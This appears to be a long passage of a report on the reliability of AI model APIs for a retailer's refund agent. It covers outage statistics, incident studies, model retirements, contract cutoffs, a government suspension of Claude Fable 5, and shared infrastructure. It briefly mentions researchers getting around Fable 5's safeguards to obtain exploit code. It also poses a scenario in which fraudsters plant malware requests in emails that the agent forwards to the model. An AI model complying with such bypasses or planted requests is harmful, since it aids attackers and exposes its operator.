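Ookla, a company that measures internet services, analysed 3.72 million complaints that Americans submitted to Downdetector between 1 January 2025 and 16 April 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026) reports that leading AI platforms had six major disruption days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. A service has a major disruption day when complaints about it exceed ten times their normal daily volume. Of the 51, Claude had 39, Gemini seven, Microsoft Copilot three and ChatGPT two.

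This is weak evidence that AI services in general have become eight times less reliable. As more people depend on a service, more of them notice and report its problems. If Ookla calculated the normal volume of complaints from the whole period, a fast-growing service would cross the threshold more easily towards the end, even if nothing else changed. The count also ignores how long problems last. Most people who complain to Downdetector are presumably using an app, whereas an API can fail without many members of the public noticing.

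The providers' own figures suggest that the trend differs by company. The average availability of Anthropic's API fell from 99.92% up to August 2024 to 99.17% in the 90 days to 10 June 2026, before recovering over the summer. The availability of OpenAI's API rose from 99.82% to between 99.94% and 99.99%. The method of calculation may have changed, but Claude's decline is probably real, because it appears in both Anthropic's figures and users' complaints.

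Luke Kehoe, Ookla's lead analyst, argues that AI is a deeper single point of failure than the cloud alone because customers take on the risks of both the cloud company and the model provider. These two risks are the inputs to the model's OR gate in the refund agent's fault tree.

### What goes wrong inside

Providers rarely explain their outages in public. Only 6% of the incident reports that Chu and colleagues collected came with a postmortem, an account of the cause published afterwards. One of the more detailed ones, OpenAI's *Elevated Errors on API and ChatGPT*, concerns an afternoon in November when up to 75% of ChatGPT requests failed. OpenAI had been doing maintenance on a database used to check who was allowed to use its services. The maintenance made both of the database's replicas, copies that answered queries, fail at once. This was a common-cause failure, like the expired certificate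 on the refund agent's servers. The main database kept running, but requests that needed the replicas failed. Engineers couldn't restore the replicas or start new ones in other regions, but eventually started two new ones in the same region. The outage lasted about three and a half hours, and OpenAI's account describes no fault in the models.

Outside suppliers also cause some outages. Anthropic's *Claude.ai, Claude Code, API, and console are experiencing degraded service* attributes two and a half hours of disruption on 3 October 2025 to an error at an upstream provider. The error exposed an unexpected fault in Anthropic's own infrastructure, which prolonged the recovery.

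In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, Microsoft engineers Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025) classified all 156 high-severity incidents on one of the company's platforms for running AI models between April and June 2025. About 60% began in the inference engine, the software that loads a model and generates its output, and about 40% of those were timeouts. About 20% of all incidents were infrastructure failures such as faulty machines. The rest were errors in a model's configuration or operational failures such as badly set alerts. These shares are approximate because, when an incident had several causes, the engineers counted only the one mentioned first in its summary.

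In such an incident, the customer's software usually receives an HTTP status code, a three-digit number that web servers return with every response.

| Code | Usual meaning | Incidents, out of 156 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | Unspecified error inside the server | 115 |
| 408 | The request took too long | 16 |
| 503 | The service is unavailable | 14 |
| 429 | Too many requests | 5 |
| 424 | Something the request depends on failed | 5 |
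| 504 | A server further along did not respond in time | 1 |

Nearly three-quarters of the incidents produced code 500, which gives almost no information about the cause. Ranganathan and colleagues take its frequency as a sign of gaps in monitoring, because the platform kept sending requests to engines that could no longer serve them. The harness can't determine from a 500 whether the fault will last ten seconds or ten hours.

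About 96% of the incidents affected only one endpoint, the address at which the platform serves a particular model. Another model on the same platform would usually have kept working, which helps customers who can switch. Whole-platform outages may still matter, because the other 4% amounts to about six incidents in three months, and each could have affected many more customers.

Automated monitors detected about 74% of the incidents, and about 28% required an urgent software change (a hotfix). Engineers ended many of the others by redirecting traffic, moving work between machines or adding capacity. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found the same preference for quick remedies in a much larger set of Microsoft incidents from June 2020 to February 2024. Bugs in code caused 21.5% of the serious incidents, but code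 changes made up only 7.6% of the fixes. Engineers under pressure often restored the previous version and looked for the bug later.

Chen and colleagues also compared generative AI with Microsoft's other cloud services. Engineers or customers, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the AI incidents, compared with 13.7% of incidents in the other services. False alarms were also more common (11.0% against 3.8%), and the average AI incident took about 1.7 times as long to mitigate. (Microsoft allowed them to publish only relative times.) These differences are partly because 45.9% of the AI services were still in development or preview. Many of their monitors were adapted from tools built for other kinds of software.

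A monitor can also be too coarse for agents. One alert that Chen and colleagues reproduce goes off when more than 4% of a service's calls have failed over the past 60 minutes. Suppose 3.9% of the refund agent's model calls fail and the harness doesn't retry them. Each refund needs four such calls, so about one refund in seven would fail without setting off such an alert.

### Why overload is hard to relieve

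The owner of an overloaded ordinary website can start more copies of it on almost any spare server. A large model needs GPUs, the specialised chips that do its calculations, with enough memory for its trained parameters and the text of every conversation in progress. A provider whose GPUs are all busy has to take some from another model, turn requests away or wait for more hardware. Ranganathan and colleagues list shortages of computing capacity and delays in allocating it among the infrastructure failures on their platform, and exhausted resources among the failures of the engine. They recommend sending requests to wherever GPUs have room, limiting the amount of text that can wait in line, and planning capacity in advance, which is the only one of the three that adds hardware.

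A service slows down well before it reaches its limit. In the simplest queueing model, the average time a request spends in the system is the processing time divided by the idle share of capacity. If processing takes one second, the average total is two seconds when the server is 50% busy, ten seconds at 90% and 100 seconds at 99%. Inference engines process many requests at once, so their numbers differ, but they also slow down sharply as they fill up. The harness may then time out on requests that the model would have completed.

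Delays can also outlast the surge in requests that caused them. For example, a provider that can process 100 requests per second but receives 110 per second for ten minutes ends up with 6,000 requests waiting. If demand then falls to 95 per second, the provider can clear only five waiting requests per second, so the backlog lasts another 20 minutes. If harnesses time out and resend their requests in the meantime, the provider does some of the work twice and takes longer to recover.

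### Worse answers without an error

Availability figures also leave out most wrong responses. Of the serious incidents that Chen and colleagues studied in depth, 49.8% showed up as degraded performance, 35.7% as failures to deploy a model, and 14.5% as invalid inference, meaning wrong or poor-quality output. Users, rather than monitors, often noticed the invalid output, because a monitor can catch it only with some record of what a good response looks like.

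Infrastructure faults can cause this even when nobody has changed the model. In a September 2025 postmortem, Anthropic traced a period of degraded answers from Claude to three infrastructure bugs. The taxonomy that Ranganathan and colleagues use covers such cases under configuration failures, which include invalid model weights and invalid output. Such a fault might cause the refund agent's model to overlook the second item in an order or approve a claim two days after the deadline. The harness's format checks would catch neither mistake.

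The retailer can look for such failures by running a fixed set of past claims, with known correct decisions, through the model every morning. With 50 claims, a rise in the error rate from 4% to 14% would raise the expected number of mistakes from two to seven, which somebody would probably notice. A rise from 4% to 6% would add only one mistake, well within normal daily variation. The retailer would need about 700 claims to catch that rise four times out of five, with a false alarm on one morning in twenty. A fault that affects only certain servers is even harder to find, because the morning's test may not reach them. The retailer should also watch the results of real cases, such as the share of claims the agent approves and the number of customers who dispute a decision.

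## Losing access to a model that is still running

The refund agent can lose its model while the provider's servers are working normally. The provider may retire the model, raise its price, close the retailer's account or end the contract, and a government may order the provider to withhold the model. In most of these cases the harness receives an error, as it would in an outage, but retrying won't help because nobody is working on a repair. The retailer may get up to six months' warning, or none.

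### Retirement

Providers retire old models partly because each one occupies GPUs that a newer one could use. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives capacity for new releases as the reason. OpenAI said it wanted to improve reliability and make it simpler to choose a model, according to an email that someone reposted on its developer forum as *Deprecation notice*.

Once Anthropic has retired a model, its API returns a 404 "not found" error for requests to that model. Google redirects some requests instead. According to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026), requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash go to newer models from 1 December 2026. Redirection keeps a neglected agent running, but its answers, speed and cost may change without an error. For an agent that pays out money, the 404 is probably safer, because somebody will notice it.

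Notice periods vary widely between sellers:

| Seller | Notice before retirement | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, generally available models | At least 6 months | Policy |
| OpenAI, specialised variants of those models | At least 3 months | Policy |
| Anthropic, publicly released models | At least 60 days | Policy |
| GitHub Copilot, several Claude models | 32 days | Announcement of 31 July 2026 |
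| DigitalOcean, models on its platform | 14 days | Policy |

OpenAI's *Deprecations* allows for shorter notice if safety or compliance requires it. Anthropic announced retirements between 76 and 189 days ahead in the first ten months of 2025, but its six announcements since December 2025 have come 60 to 62 days ahead, little more than its minimum. Anthropic lists the earliest possible retirement date for each active model, which for its recent models is one year after release. Claude Opus 4.1 lasted exactly a year and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lasted 14 months, so a company that builds on Claude can expect to change models about once a year.

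The last two rows of the table concern intermediaries, which sell access to other companies' models. An intermediary can drop a model while its developer still runs it. GitHub (2026) removed Claude Opus 4.6 from its coding assistant Copilot on 1 September, although Anthropic won't retire that model before February 2027. T-Systems' *Scheduled for Retirement* lists 30 November 2026 as the last day for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, more than six months before Anthropic's earliest retirement date for either. DigitalOcean's *Model Support Policy* promises only two weeks' notice. Amazon Bedrock, which offers Claude to Amazon's cloud customers, also sets its own retirement dates. Anthropic emails customers who use a retiring model through its own API, but advises cloud customers to check their dates themselves.

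Other parts of a provider's service can disappear too. OpenAI gave customers until 30 November 2026 to move the prompts they had stored on its platform into their own code, and it set the same shutdown date for Agent Builder, one of its tools for making agents. A fine-tuned model, which a customer has trained further on its own examples, retires with the base model it was built on. Even a provider's recommended replacement may reject requests that the old model accepted. Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5 as the replacement for Claude Opus 4.5, which will retire in January 2027, but Opus 5.5 returns an error if the harness sets a non-default temperature, the number that controls how much the model's output varies.

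### Prices and limits

When a provider retires a model, its customers can end up paying more even if no existing model's price rises. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 mini on 11 December 2026 after six months' notice. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) compares its prices with those of the recommended replacement, GPT-6.1 Terra, and of a cheaper model, GPT-6 Luna. Providers charge by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. The last column applies these prices to the invented retailer, assuming that it handles 20,000 refunds a month and that each uses 10,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens.

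| Model | Price per million tokens, input / output | Monthly cost for the invented retailer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | $0.25 / $2.00 | $90 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | $1.00 / $5.00 | $300 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $30 |

The retailer can easily afford the extra $210. A company that sells a similar agent for one cent per task can't, because its cost per task would rise from 0.45 cents to 1.5 cents. Luna might solve the problem, but only if it handles the work well enough, which takes time to test. The recommended replacement can also change during the notice period. On 13 November, TecAdmin listed GPT-6.1 Sol as the replacement for GPT-5, and by 1 December it listed GPT-6.2 Sol.

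Limits on use can change faster than prices. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced on 30 June that subscribers to several of the company's plans could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on its new model, Claude Fable 5, until 7 July. After that they would need to use credits, so they had a week's notice. A harness that exceeds an API's rate limit normally receives code 429, so operators may at first mistake a lowered limit for temporary heavy demand at the provider.

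### When the provider ends the relationship

Cursor is a coding tool that offers models from several providers. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor's developer on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* announced that OpenAI intended to stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November. A change-of-control clause in the contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after Cursor changed owners. OpenAI said the 76 days' notice was the longest the contract provided for, but it would supply no future models in the meantime.

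OpenAI said it was ending access because it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It said that after Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company broke its contract with OpenAI, and that Musk had admitted under oath that his company xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. Twitter and xAI are now part of SpaceX. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* quoted the reply of Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, that his company had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure". According to the market research firm IDC (2026), the withdrawal would also affect competition, because customers could no longer use OpenAI's models through Cursor, a leading competitor to OpenAI's own coding agent, Codex. That doesn't show that OpenAI's stated reason was false, because OpenAI could both distrust SpaceX and gain from cutting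 off Cursor.

The cutoff never happened. On 12 November, OpenAI extended access, and Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* notes that it set no new deadline. On 2 December, OpenAI announced an agreement to keep its models in the tool, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agreement adds protections around the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs. OpenAI has not said what these protections are. For the 20 days between the two announcements, teams that had waited did not know when their access would end. Those that had moved their work elsewhere in October turned out not to have needed to.

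Cursor had little to lose, because OpenAI's models served only about 5% of its user traffic. Users who depended on those models had more at stake, and they weren't parties to the contract. They could have connected their own OpenAI accounts, but according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026), this would have worked only for supported chat and agent requests, not for autocomplete, background agents or automations. Unattended work in Cursor would therefore have had to move to another model or tool.

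A provider can also close a single customer's account, for example over an unpaid bill or a suspected breach of its terms. The refund agent is at risk of this because it forwards strangers' emails to the model. If a fraudster filled a hundred refund requests with instructions for making malware, and the provider's misuse filter attributed them to the retailer, the provider might suspend the account before anyone read an appeal. A second key or model on the same account would stop working too.

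### When a government intervenes

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected cybersecurity partners. Three days later, a US government order required it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and gave no details of the security concern behind it. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg Government that the Commerce Department had sent the order (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans.

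The order followed a report in which Amazon researchers described a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted it to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that several less capable models could do the same, including one of OpenAI's. Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a stake in the result, although anyone with access to the other models could repeat the comparison. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. According to 9to5Mac, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity.

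Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, about 18 days after the suspension. For customers of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, Anthropic promised only to restore it as quickly as possible. The restored model has a stricter filter, which blocks harmless coding requests more often than before and sends blocked requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Customers' June tests were therefore partly out of date by July.

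The suspension did not visibly lower Anthropic's availability figures. On 26 August, the company reported 99.46% availability for its API over the previous 90 days, a period that includes the whole suspension. If the suspension had counted as a major outage, the figure would have been about 80% at most. If it had counted as a partial outage, at 30% of its length, the figure would have been about 94%.

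The damage to agents was probably limited, because Fable 5 was only three days old and Anthropic's other models kept working. The same order against a model that companies had used for a year would have stopped many more agents. A second American provider may not fully protect against such orders. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that OpenAI, at the government's request, initially limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. That request delayed a new model and existing users lost nothing, but it shows that one government can restrict two competing suppliers in the same month. In the fault tree, their shared jurisdiction is a possible common cause.

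Governments can also restrict a model's customers. In March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. This was reportedly the first public use of the label against an American company, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). Financial Express' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic’s powerful AI models* traces the dispute to Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic challenged the label in two courts. An appeals court refused to suspend it, but a federal judge suspended it with a preliminary injunction, and the underlying suit was still open in July. A company that sells to the government could therefore need legal advice on whether it may use a model that is still running.

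### Why a service credit doesn't cover the loss

Some contracts promise a service credit, a discount on the customer's bill, if availability falls below an agreed level. The provider calculates the credit from what the customer pays for the model, but the customer's loss depends on the work the model was doing.

Suppose the retailer pays $300 a month for GPT-6.1 Terra, and its contract promises a 10% credit for any month with less than 99.5% availability. The model is down for two days, so staff handle the 1,333 refunds by hand. At six minutes each, this takes 133 hours and costs about $3,300 at $25 an hour, but the credit is only $30. Even a credit for the whole month's bill would cover less than a tenth of the staff cost, and it would not compensate for annoyed customers.

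The provider may not owe a credit when it withdraws a model on purpose. If the contract defines availability as the share of requests that the API answers without a server error, a 404 for a retired model may not reduce it. A credit toward future bills is also useless to a customer whose account the provider has closed. The retailer should find out how its contract defines availability, but it shouldn't count on credits to pay for its backup.

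### Immediate withdrawal and time to move

Providers have a good reason to keep the right to withdraw a model immediately. If somebody finds a way to make a model help with attacks on hospitals, a provider bound to give 60 days' notice would have to keep selling it throughout that period. Anthropic says that for the most severe jailbreaks (techniques that bypass a model's safeguards), it will start deploying countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity. It also agrees that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but it objected to the June order on the grounds that this power should come from a transparent statutory process grounded in technical facts.

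Customers who accept all of this may still need time before they lose access, because an agent that loses its model halfway through a refund can harm people who have nothing to do with the security problem. A provider could also misuse this emergency power by presenting a commercial decision as a safety measure, and customers would have little means of checking.

Anthropic restored Fable 5 with a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases and leaves most other requests alone. This suggests that a provider could block some requests instead of withdrawing the whole model. But Anthropic developed the filter during a suspension of more than two weeks, and nobody can count on having one ready on the first evening. A contract can require full notice when the provider withdraws access for commercial reasons, and let it act immediately for safety or legal reasons if it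 explains the decision in writing afterward. A substitute that already works is still the only reliable protection against a withdrawal without notice.

### An exit plan for the refund agent

According to the retailer's dependency map, switching to another provider's model would take an estimated two weeks. That fits comfortably within Anthropic's 60-day notice period and only just within DigitalOcean's 14 days, but it leaves no time to switch if access ends suddenly on a Friday evening. Most of the two weeks is spent on testing and approval, which the retailer can do in advance.

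The retailer should prepare two substitutes. An older model from the same provider is easier to switch to, and would have been enough during the suspension of Fable 5. A model from another provider, under a separate account, also works if the retailer's account with the first provider is closed or its contract is cancelled. Once a month, the retailer should run its fixed set of past claims through both substitutes and record the error rates. It should also check their retirement dates, because a plan written in August 2026 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the substitute would have stopped working on 30 November.

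A third possibility is an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone may download. A hosting company can still drop such a model, but the retailer could rent it from another host or run it on its own machines, which would mean paying for GPUs and maintaining them.

The plan also lists what the retailer must keep outside the provider's systems:

- the prompts and the refund rules they contain
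- the past claims with their correct decisions
- the log of model calls
- any examples used for fine-tuning

*OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (Popular AI, 2026) makes a similar argument about coding tools and adds project rules and the agent's stored memory to the list. The retailer should export all of this on a schedule, because it may not be able to log in after the account closes. The data includes customers' emails and order details, so the copies need the same protection as the originals.

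The retailer asks for a contract that gives it at least 60 days' notice of retirements, price rises and cancellation, including cancellation after a change of ownership, and 30 days of access to its stored data after the contract ends. A small customer may have to accept the provider's standard terms, in which case it should write the actual notice period into the plan and make sure it can switch in less time. If it buys through an intermediary, the intermediary's notice period applies. Retirement notices should go to a shared mailbox, since the employee who opened the account may have left.

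Finally, the plan names the person who decides, here the head of customer service. She can order the switch without a meeting and has a budget for the higher bill. If access disappears without notice, she decides within an hour whether to use a substitute or let staff handle refunds by hand. If the provider announces a cutoff, she decides four weeks before the date, even if negotiations are continuing. That leaves two weeks for the switch and two weeks to spare. A deputy has the same authority when she is away.

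## Infrastructure shared by competing providers

The exit plan lets the refund agent fall back on a second company's model, but competing providers buy servers and network services from many of the same suppliers, and sometimes from each other. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all began to fail within about 80 minutes. It is unclear from the companies' explanations how much the three failures had in common.

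### The layers beneath a model API

When the refund agent calls a model, the request passes through several layers that the model provider may not own. The domain name system (DNS) translates the API's name into a numerical address. That address often belongs to a content delivery network, such as Cloudflare's, which blocks attacks and forwards the remaining traffic to the service. The request then reaches a cloud region, a group of data centres in one area that share control software, and finally a hall of GPUs with its own power and cooling.

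| Layer | How rivals come to share it | What they lose if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Domain names | They use the same company's name servers | Software can't find servers that are running normally |
| Content delivery network | Few companies can absorb very large attacks | Users see errors although the models work |
| Cloud region | The largest regions have the most capacity and services | Storage, logins and new servers may fail together |
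| Data centre | One provider rents space or chips from another | Every model that depends on the site stops or slows down |
| Chips | They rely on the same manufacturer | Running models continue, but new capacity and replacements run short |

Few companies can supply computing power on the scale that large models need, so competing AI developers often rent it from the same providers. OpenAI, which had long relied on Microsoft's cloud, signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon in November 2025. That month Anthropic, already a large Amazon customer, agreed to buy $30 billion of capacity from Microsoft. Anthropic's IPO prospectus, filed in October 2026, describes the company's dependence on Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Broadcom, and on chips made in Taiwan by TSMC. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic also warned investors that cloud providers with their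 own models might favour those models when allocating capacity.

Using several suppliers makes a provider more resilient, because if one fails, the others can carry some of the load. Claude, for example, runs on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and customers can reach it through Anthropic's own API, Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud (Anthropic, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, 2025). But each added supplier is also one more that the provider may share with a competitor.

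Sharing a supplier is less serious than sharing a building. If one provider rents from Amazon in Virginia and another in Ireland, only a fault that crosses regions will stop both. The region or site therefore matters more to the retailer's fault tree than the supplier's name.

Anthropic shares data centres with SpaceXAI, the part of SpaceX that was formerly xAI and develops Grok. SpaceXAI runs two large sites in the Memphis area, Colossus and Colossus II. According to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for access to capacity at both until May 2029. Either company may end the agreements with 90 days' notice. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX rented out Colossus because slow connections and mismatched chips made it hard to link to the company's other data centres.

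The arrangement has since grown. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, or about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, which it expects in December 2026. It has also committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years, an average of $0.9 billion a month. SpaceXAI, a direct competitor, may therefore soon be one of the largest suppliers of the infrastructure Claude runs on.

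### What happened on 3 September 2026

The companies' status notices record that Thursday morning fairly well. The times below are in UTC, seven hours ahead of Pacific time. They come from WIRED, CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, Notebookcheck, a copy of Anthropic's notices in Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), and a copy of Cursor's notices in Pingoru's *Elevated errors for Anthropic Models* (2026).

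| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 13:23 | Errors begin on several Claude models; Anthropic's first notice follows at 13:26 |
| 13:30 | Grok's outage begins |
| 13:41 | Anthropic reports that it has identified the cause |
| 13:50 | Anthropic lists seven affected models: two versions each of Mythos and Fable, and Opus 5, 4.8 and 4.6 |
| 14:17 | Cursor warns its users that requests to Claude are failing |
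| 14:43 | OpenAI's routing error begins |
| 14:58 | OpenAI opens an incident for ChatGPT and Codex |
| 15:17 | OpenAI puts a fix in place |
| 15:25 | Only Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 still have raised error rates |
| 16:16 | The effect on Claude ends |
| 17:05 | SpaceXAI marks Grok's outage as over |

The least certain part of the timeline is when OpenAI's outage ended. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) notes that OpenAI's status page recorded a second period of errors after the first fix. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* gives the resolution time as 16:15, but Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) gives it as 16:55. The end time affects estimates of how long all three services were impaired at once. In *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping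 Outages*, Ticong (2026) calculated 93 minutes, measured from the start of OpenAI's routing error to Claude's recovery. If ChatGPT had worked normally from 15:17, the overlap would have been 34 minutes. Because of the second period of errors, the true figure is probably between the two.

There is little evidence that Google's Gemini was a fourth service to fail, as some reports claimed. Users complained, but CircleID found no Gemini incident that day in Google's cloud health history. International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports* mentions only a fault in Google AI Studio that affected newly created API keys.

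The morning's outages were also less disruptive for agents than for people using chatbots. Grok's API failed in both of its US regions and Claude's API returned errors, so an agent that used one as its main model and the other as its backup could have stopped. But International Business Times lists 15 components of ChatGPT and four of Codex for OpenAI's incident, and doesn't mention the API. An agent that switched from Claude to OpenAI's API may have kept working. So may one that switched to Claude Sonnet 5, which wasn't on Anthropic's list and seems to have had only brief trouble shortly after 16:00.

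The companies confirmed little about the causes. SpaceXAI blamed Grok's failure on "an outage at our Memphis compute center" and apologised to its "impacted compute partners", whom it did not name. Elon Musk promised corrective action but didn't say what had gone wrong at the site. An Anthropic spokesperson called Claude's problem an "infrastructure issue" without identifying an outside supplier, and the company declined to comment to WIRED. OpenAI attributed its failure to a routing error. By the next day, none of the three had published a detailed root-cause account, and nobody had shown that the three failures had a common cause.

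### A shared site, displaced users or coincidence

The three explanations in circulation involve different kinds of failure. A fault at a shared site would be a common-cause failure. It would be a cascade if users leaving Claude and Grok overloaded ChatGPT. The third explanation is that independent failures happened to overlap. Different explanations may be right for different pairs of services.

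A shared site is the best explanation for the Claude and Grok outages. They began about seven minutes apart, Anthropic rents capacity in Memphis, and SpaceXAI said that the outage there had affected partners. The seven Claude models that failed may have depended more heavily on Memphis than those that kept working. IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) mentions "529 Overloaded" errors, which would fit a sudden loss of capacity, but that detail comes from an AI-written summary and doesn't appear in Anthropic's own notices on the same page.

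The link remains an inference, partly because Claude has failed in similar ways for other reasons. Two Claude models had errors on 26 and 27 March, before the Memphis agreements existed. According to Anthropic's explanation, reproduced in Pingoru's *Anthropic incident* (2026), a network problem inside its infrastructure had disrupted communication between parts of its system, and engineers solved it by moving the work to healthy machines. Anthropic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) describes another failure across Claude models on 16 July, which lasted 3 hours and 45 minutes.

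On 3 September, Claude recovered 49 minutes before Grok. Anthropic may have moved its work out of Memphis, as it had moved work in March, or it may have repaired an unrelated fault. SpaceXAI didn't specify whether "Memphis" meant Colossus, Colossus II or something that serves both, such as a network link. When Claude failed again on 21 September, complaints about Grok also rose briefly, according to Hindustan Times' *Claude down update*, but complaints alone don't prove that Grok failed.

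Memphis does not readily explain ChatGPT's failure. OpenAI is not known to rent capacity there, and its routing error began 73 minutes after Grok's outage. ITPro reports a theory from users on X that ChatGPT failed because people who had lost Claude and Grok moved to it in large numbers. This is possible, since a sudden load can overwhelm a backup service and expose a routing fault that lighter traffic would not. The delay counts somewhat against the theory, because many users would have tried another chatbot within minutes. But the working day was just starting on the American west coast, so displaced users could have added to the usual morning rise in traffic. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing its traffic for the hour before 14:43, since normal demand would disprove the theory.

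International Business Times' *Claude Down?* cites a tracker that counted 79 Claude incidents in the 90 days to late September. At that rate, the chance that a Claude incident would begin within seven minutes before or after a given Grok outage is roughly estimated at less than 1%. This somewhat understates the likelihood of coincidence, because a close match between any two providers on any other day would have been just as striking. Still, together with the lease and SpaceXAI's apology, it makes a common cause for Claude and Grok much more likely than chance.

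By contrast, chance alone could explain why ChatGPT's outage overlapped with Claude's. IsDown's *AI Systems Status Report January 2026* (2026) recorded about 89 hours of Claude incidents in a month of 744 hours. A ChatGPT outage starting at a random moment that month would have had about a 12% chance of coinciding with an open Claude incident, and a higher chance during American working hours, when incidents cluster. The chance of coinciding with a serious incident was lower, because most were minor. Most likely, a fault in Memphis stopped Grok and impaired Claude, while OpenAI's routing error was a separate failure, which displaced users may or may not have made worse.

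### Two outages with a documented path

The causes of two earlier outages are much better known, because the companies responsible published postmortems within days. Neither outage began with broken hardware.

Amazon's cloud, Amazon Web Services (AWS), failed in its Northern Virginia region on 20 October 2025. Amazon's postmortem traces the failure to the software that maintains the DNS records of DynamoDB, a database service. Two copies of a program were updating the records at the same time. One ran unusually slowly and replaced the current set of addresses with an old one. The other copy, which had applied the newer set, then deleted sets it classed as out of date, including the one now in use. This left DynamoDB without a listed address, so other software could not find it even though the database was running.

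Engineers restored the addresses in less than three hours, but by then the system that starts new virtual servers in the region, which depended on DynamoDB, had a backlog it could not clear. The equipment that distributes network traffic then developed faults, and Amazon took about 15 hours in all to return its services to normal. Perplexity, an AI search company, went down, and its chief executive attributed the outage to AWS.

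Nordic APIs' *API Reliability Report 2026* (2026) counts 141 affected services. It also reports that Atlassian's work-tracking tools were impaired for 22 hours, even though they ran in several AWS regions, because some of its software in other regions still made calls to the damaged region in Virginia. A simple dependency map would have shown that Atlassian had a substitute for Virginia. The traces that the refund agent's engineer collects could reveal calls like these if they record the region as well as the service.

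Cloudflare's outage on 18 November 2025 began with a change to database permissions. According to Cloudflare's postmortem, the change caused a query to return duplicate rows, which doubled the size of a file that the company uses to distinguish bots from people. Cloudflare sends this file to its servers around the world every few minutes. The software that read the file crashed when the number of entries exceeded a fixed limit. For a while, good and bad versions alternated, so the network kept recovering and failing, and engineers at first suspected an attack.

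Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours. Nordic APIs lists parts of X and OpenAI among the affected services, along with Downdetector, where many people would have checked for outages. News reports that day also named Claude. Users could lose access to the models even while the models were working, because the fault was in the layer that carried their requests. Some customers on an older version of Cloudflare's software saw no errors, but the bot filter scored every visitor as a bot, so any of these customers that blocked bots would have turned away real people.

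Separate buildings would have been little protection against either fault, because the bad file reached Cloudflare's data centres everywhere and Amazon's missing addresses affected a whole region. The same was true of a faulty update to Google Cloud's quota system in June 2025, which Nordic APIs says spread worldwide and affected 76 services for three hours. Cloudflare was affected too, because one of its storage products relied partly on Google's cloud. A customer that used both companies to avoid depending on either one could have lost service from both. Shared control software therefore belongs beside shared sites in the fault tree as a possible common cause.

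### What customers cannot see

On 3 September, customers could see which services were failing but not what connected them. Duke University's technology office, which supports staff and students who use both ChatGPT and Claude, first reported a widespread OpenAI outage in its log, *AI* (Duke University, 2026). It added Claude at 15:29 UTC, two hours after Anthropic's first notice. Cursor reported in its own log at 14:17 that the fault was "upstream" at Anthropic, but neither organization mentioned Memphis.

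Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that without a clear cause, companies can't judge how concentrated their dependencies are or how likely the failure is to happen again. This uncertainty makes it hard to decide whether the refund agent should use Grok as a backup for Claude. Grok is a poor substitute if Claude failed because of a problem in Memphis, but it may be as good as any other model if the two failures were unrelated.

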